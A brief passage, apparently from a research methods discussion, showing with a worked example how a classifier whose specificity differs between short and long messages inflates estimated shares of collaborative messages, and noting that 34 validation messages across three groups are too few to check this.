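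Suppose 30% of the messages in both groups are collaborative and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80, but its specificity is 0.90 on short messages and 0.70 on long ones. It would then report 31% collaborative messages for a group that wrote short messages and 45% for one that wrote long ones. Checking for this requires estimating error rates separately for each group, and 34 acronym messages spread over three groups provide only about 11 per group.
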